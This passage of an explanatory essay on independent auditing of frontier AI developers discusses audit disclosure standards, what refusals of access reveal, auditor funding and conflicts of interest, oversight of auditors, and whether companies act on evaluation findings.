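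This would prevent a company from quoting only the best sentence of a critical report. The auditor should also state what would make its verdict lapse, such as a new version of the model or a change to the filters.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a more detailed checklist. An audit card covers six subjects:

- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background, which can be anonymous
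- **What:** the system, the purpose of the test, and what would make the result out of date
- **How:** the methods, and how to interpret the scores
- **Access and resources:** what the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power
- **Integrity:** who chose the auditors, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- **Review:** who checked the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

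For all six, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, including developers' own reports. A report got 2 points for covering a subject comprehensively, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for leaving it out. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. None of the reports said explicitly what would make its results out of date. Governments and companies had done little to demand better reporting. Of 21 laws, policies and other governance documents, only two required or recommended reporting on access and resources.

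These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report that nobody had reviewed could get full marks for review if its writers disclosed this and explained why. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that readers cannot tell from a card whether its contents are true, and that small evaluators may not have time to fill one in.

Evaluators have since written their own standard, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 calls for:

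- disclosure of who the evaluator is, what it examined, and any limits on its access or on what it can publish
- disclosure of conflicts of interest, including financial dependence
- payment that does not depend on the result
- freedom for the evaluator to choose its methods, its measures and what counts as success.

The last item matters because a developer that chooses the measure can pick one it will do well on. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors register their questions and pass marks before seeing any results. An auditor that keeps its questions secret could register a cryptographic fingerprint of them instead.

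### What can readers learn from a refusal?

A developer can refuse some requests without making an audit worthless, as long as the auditor can report the refusals. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks evaluators to be open about their access and the terms of the evaluation as well as their findings. To do that, an auditor needs the right to publish what it asked for, what the developer refused, and what kinds of information the developer cut from the report.

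A refusal is informative because a developer with something to hide is more likely to refuse. How informative it is depends on how often an innocent developer would refuse the same request. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's records show serious gaps in its monitoring. With invented refusal rates, the reader's estimate would change like this:

| What the auditor asks for | Refusals by developers with gaps | Refusals by developers without gaps | Chance of gaps after a refusal |
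|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of all the records to take away | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Remote access to all the records | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| A random sample, read under supervision at the developer's office | 90% | 5% | 82% |

Of every 100 developers, 20 have gaps, and 18 of those refuse remote access. Of the 80 without gaps, 24 refuse. So 18 of the 42 refusals, or 43%, come from developers with gaps.

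A developer may reply that it refused for security reasons, and this can be a good reply. Outside access carries the risks that Hurel and colleagues rated, and Brundage and colleagues mention that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen. Readers of the table can infer almost nothing from a refusal to hand over a copy of everything.

A developer can have innocent reasons for refusing an auditor's request, but they become less convincing as the auditor offers safer ways to look. A developer that won't let a vetted person read a small sample on its own computers needs a more specific reason. Offering a secure room or enclave therefore helps readers judge a refusal, because it removes innocent reasons for refusing. The auditor should publish the alternatives it offered along with the original request.

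A developer's specific reason for refusing an auditor access to records may also be secret. For example, the records might reveal a security hole that the developer has not yet fixed. The developer could explain this in confidence to an arbitrator, who would tell the public only whether the reason was adequate. The auditor may also have to describe the refusal in general terms, since "refused access to July's training run" would reveal to competitors that a training run took place in July.

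Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite standards from financial auditing. Those standards are milder. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, rather than concluding that the accounts are false. The same approach seems right for AI. "We could not establish whether the monitoring worked" is fair to a developer with a good reason for refusing access, and is clearly not a pass.

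Every audit report should have a section on the requests the developer refused, even if it refused none. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the developer agreed to everything or stopped the auditor from mentioning refusals. The auditor should also list all its requests, because an auditor that asks for very little will rarely be refused.

### Who pays the auditor?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some got money from developers they helped to evaluate. The funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

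A fee that doesn't depend on the result still leaves an auditor wanting to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues compare this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for clients led to "rubber stamping". They propose several further rules:

- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs.
- Auditing firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting.
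- People should wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction.
- No single client should provide too much of an auditor's income.

Auditors in other fields can usually earn no more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees from one client. An auditor that earned equal fees from five AI developers would get 20% from each, so it would need more clients to stay within either limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. They would also let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks on an audit, but not lead it, because there are too few experts to exclude them all.

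The money could come from insurers, customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. A levy could be as small as 0.05% of turnover. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion would then pay $20 million a year, enough for about twenty audits at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one of these options, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

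The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This is overstated, since government testers also evaluate models, but most private evaluators need an invitation to see anything secret.

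Changing who pays does not solve this problem. Transluce works at OpenAI for free and still needs OpenAI's permission to return. A clearinghouse would make auditors more independent if it also assigned them to companies, but developers would have to agree to this or a law would have to require it.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the evaluators' own rules, AEF-1, are too weak. They do not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. They require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but do not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes ties between the forum's members and the AI industry through donors,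 board members and former company staff.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. For example, an evaluator could disclose job offers and take anyone considering one off the audit. Bak-Coleman's objection that evaluators may go easy on a company to keep their access is harder to address, because disclosing the pressure does not remove it. Many people who worked on the proposals by Brundage and colleagues also belong to organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits, though the proposed rules would restrict them too.

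Friendship can also compromise an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Yet he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people. A company could rotate the auditors it hosts, or colleagues who have never worked on site could review an auditor's conclusions.

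### Who checks the auditors?

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI. The nonprofit could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results. It could also test auditors on models with planted faults, like those in the AuditBench experiments. If it published how often each auditor missed a serious fault, readers could tell careful auditors from careless ones without seeing any developer's secrets.

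The overseers would have to be trustworthy as well. Brundage and colleagues want many of the board's members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members. Some auditors may also need legal protection, because a company whose share price fell after a critical report might sue, and most auditors have much less money than the companies they examine.

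Until such a body exists, readers can compare auditors with each other. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. If two auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. But if the auditors use the same methods or worry about losing the same donor, a second opinion adds much less.

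### Do companies act on the findings?

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

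Researchers picked out 211 findings that an identifiable model or developer might pose a credible hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

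Governments did little more. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Outsiders can't tell how large the overstatement is. Companies could help by answering each serious finding in public, even if only to say that they disagree or have fixed the problem in a way they cannot describe. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes.

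Other critics worry that auditors may check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed auditing system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit on biological weapons and advertise itself as safe, even if nobody had checked how its model treats users in distress.

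Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none. An auditor with a narrower question and the right to interview the staff responsible might learn more, and could more easily explain its findings to the public.
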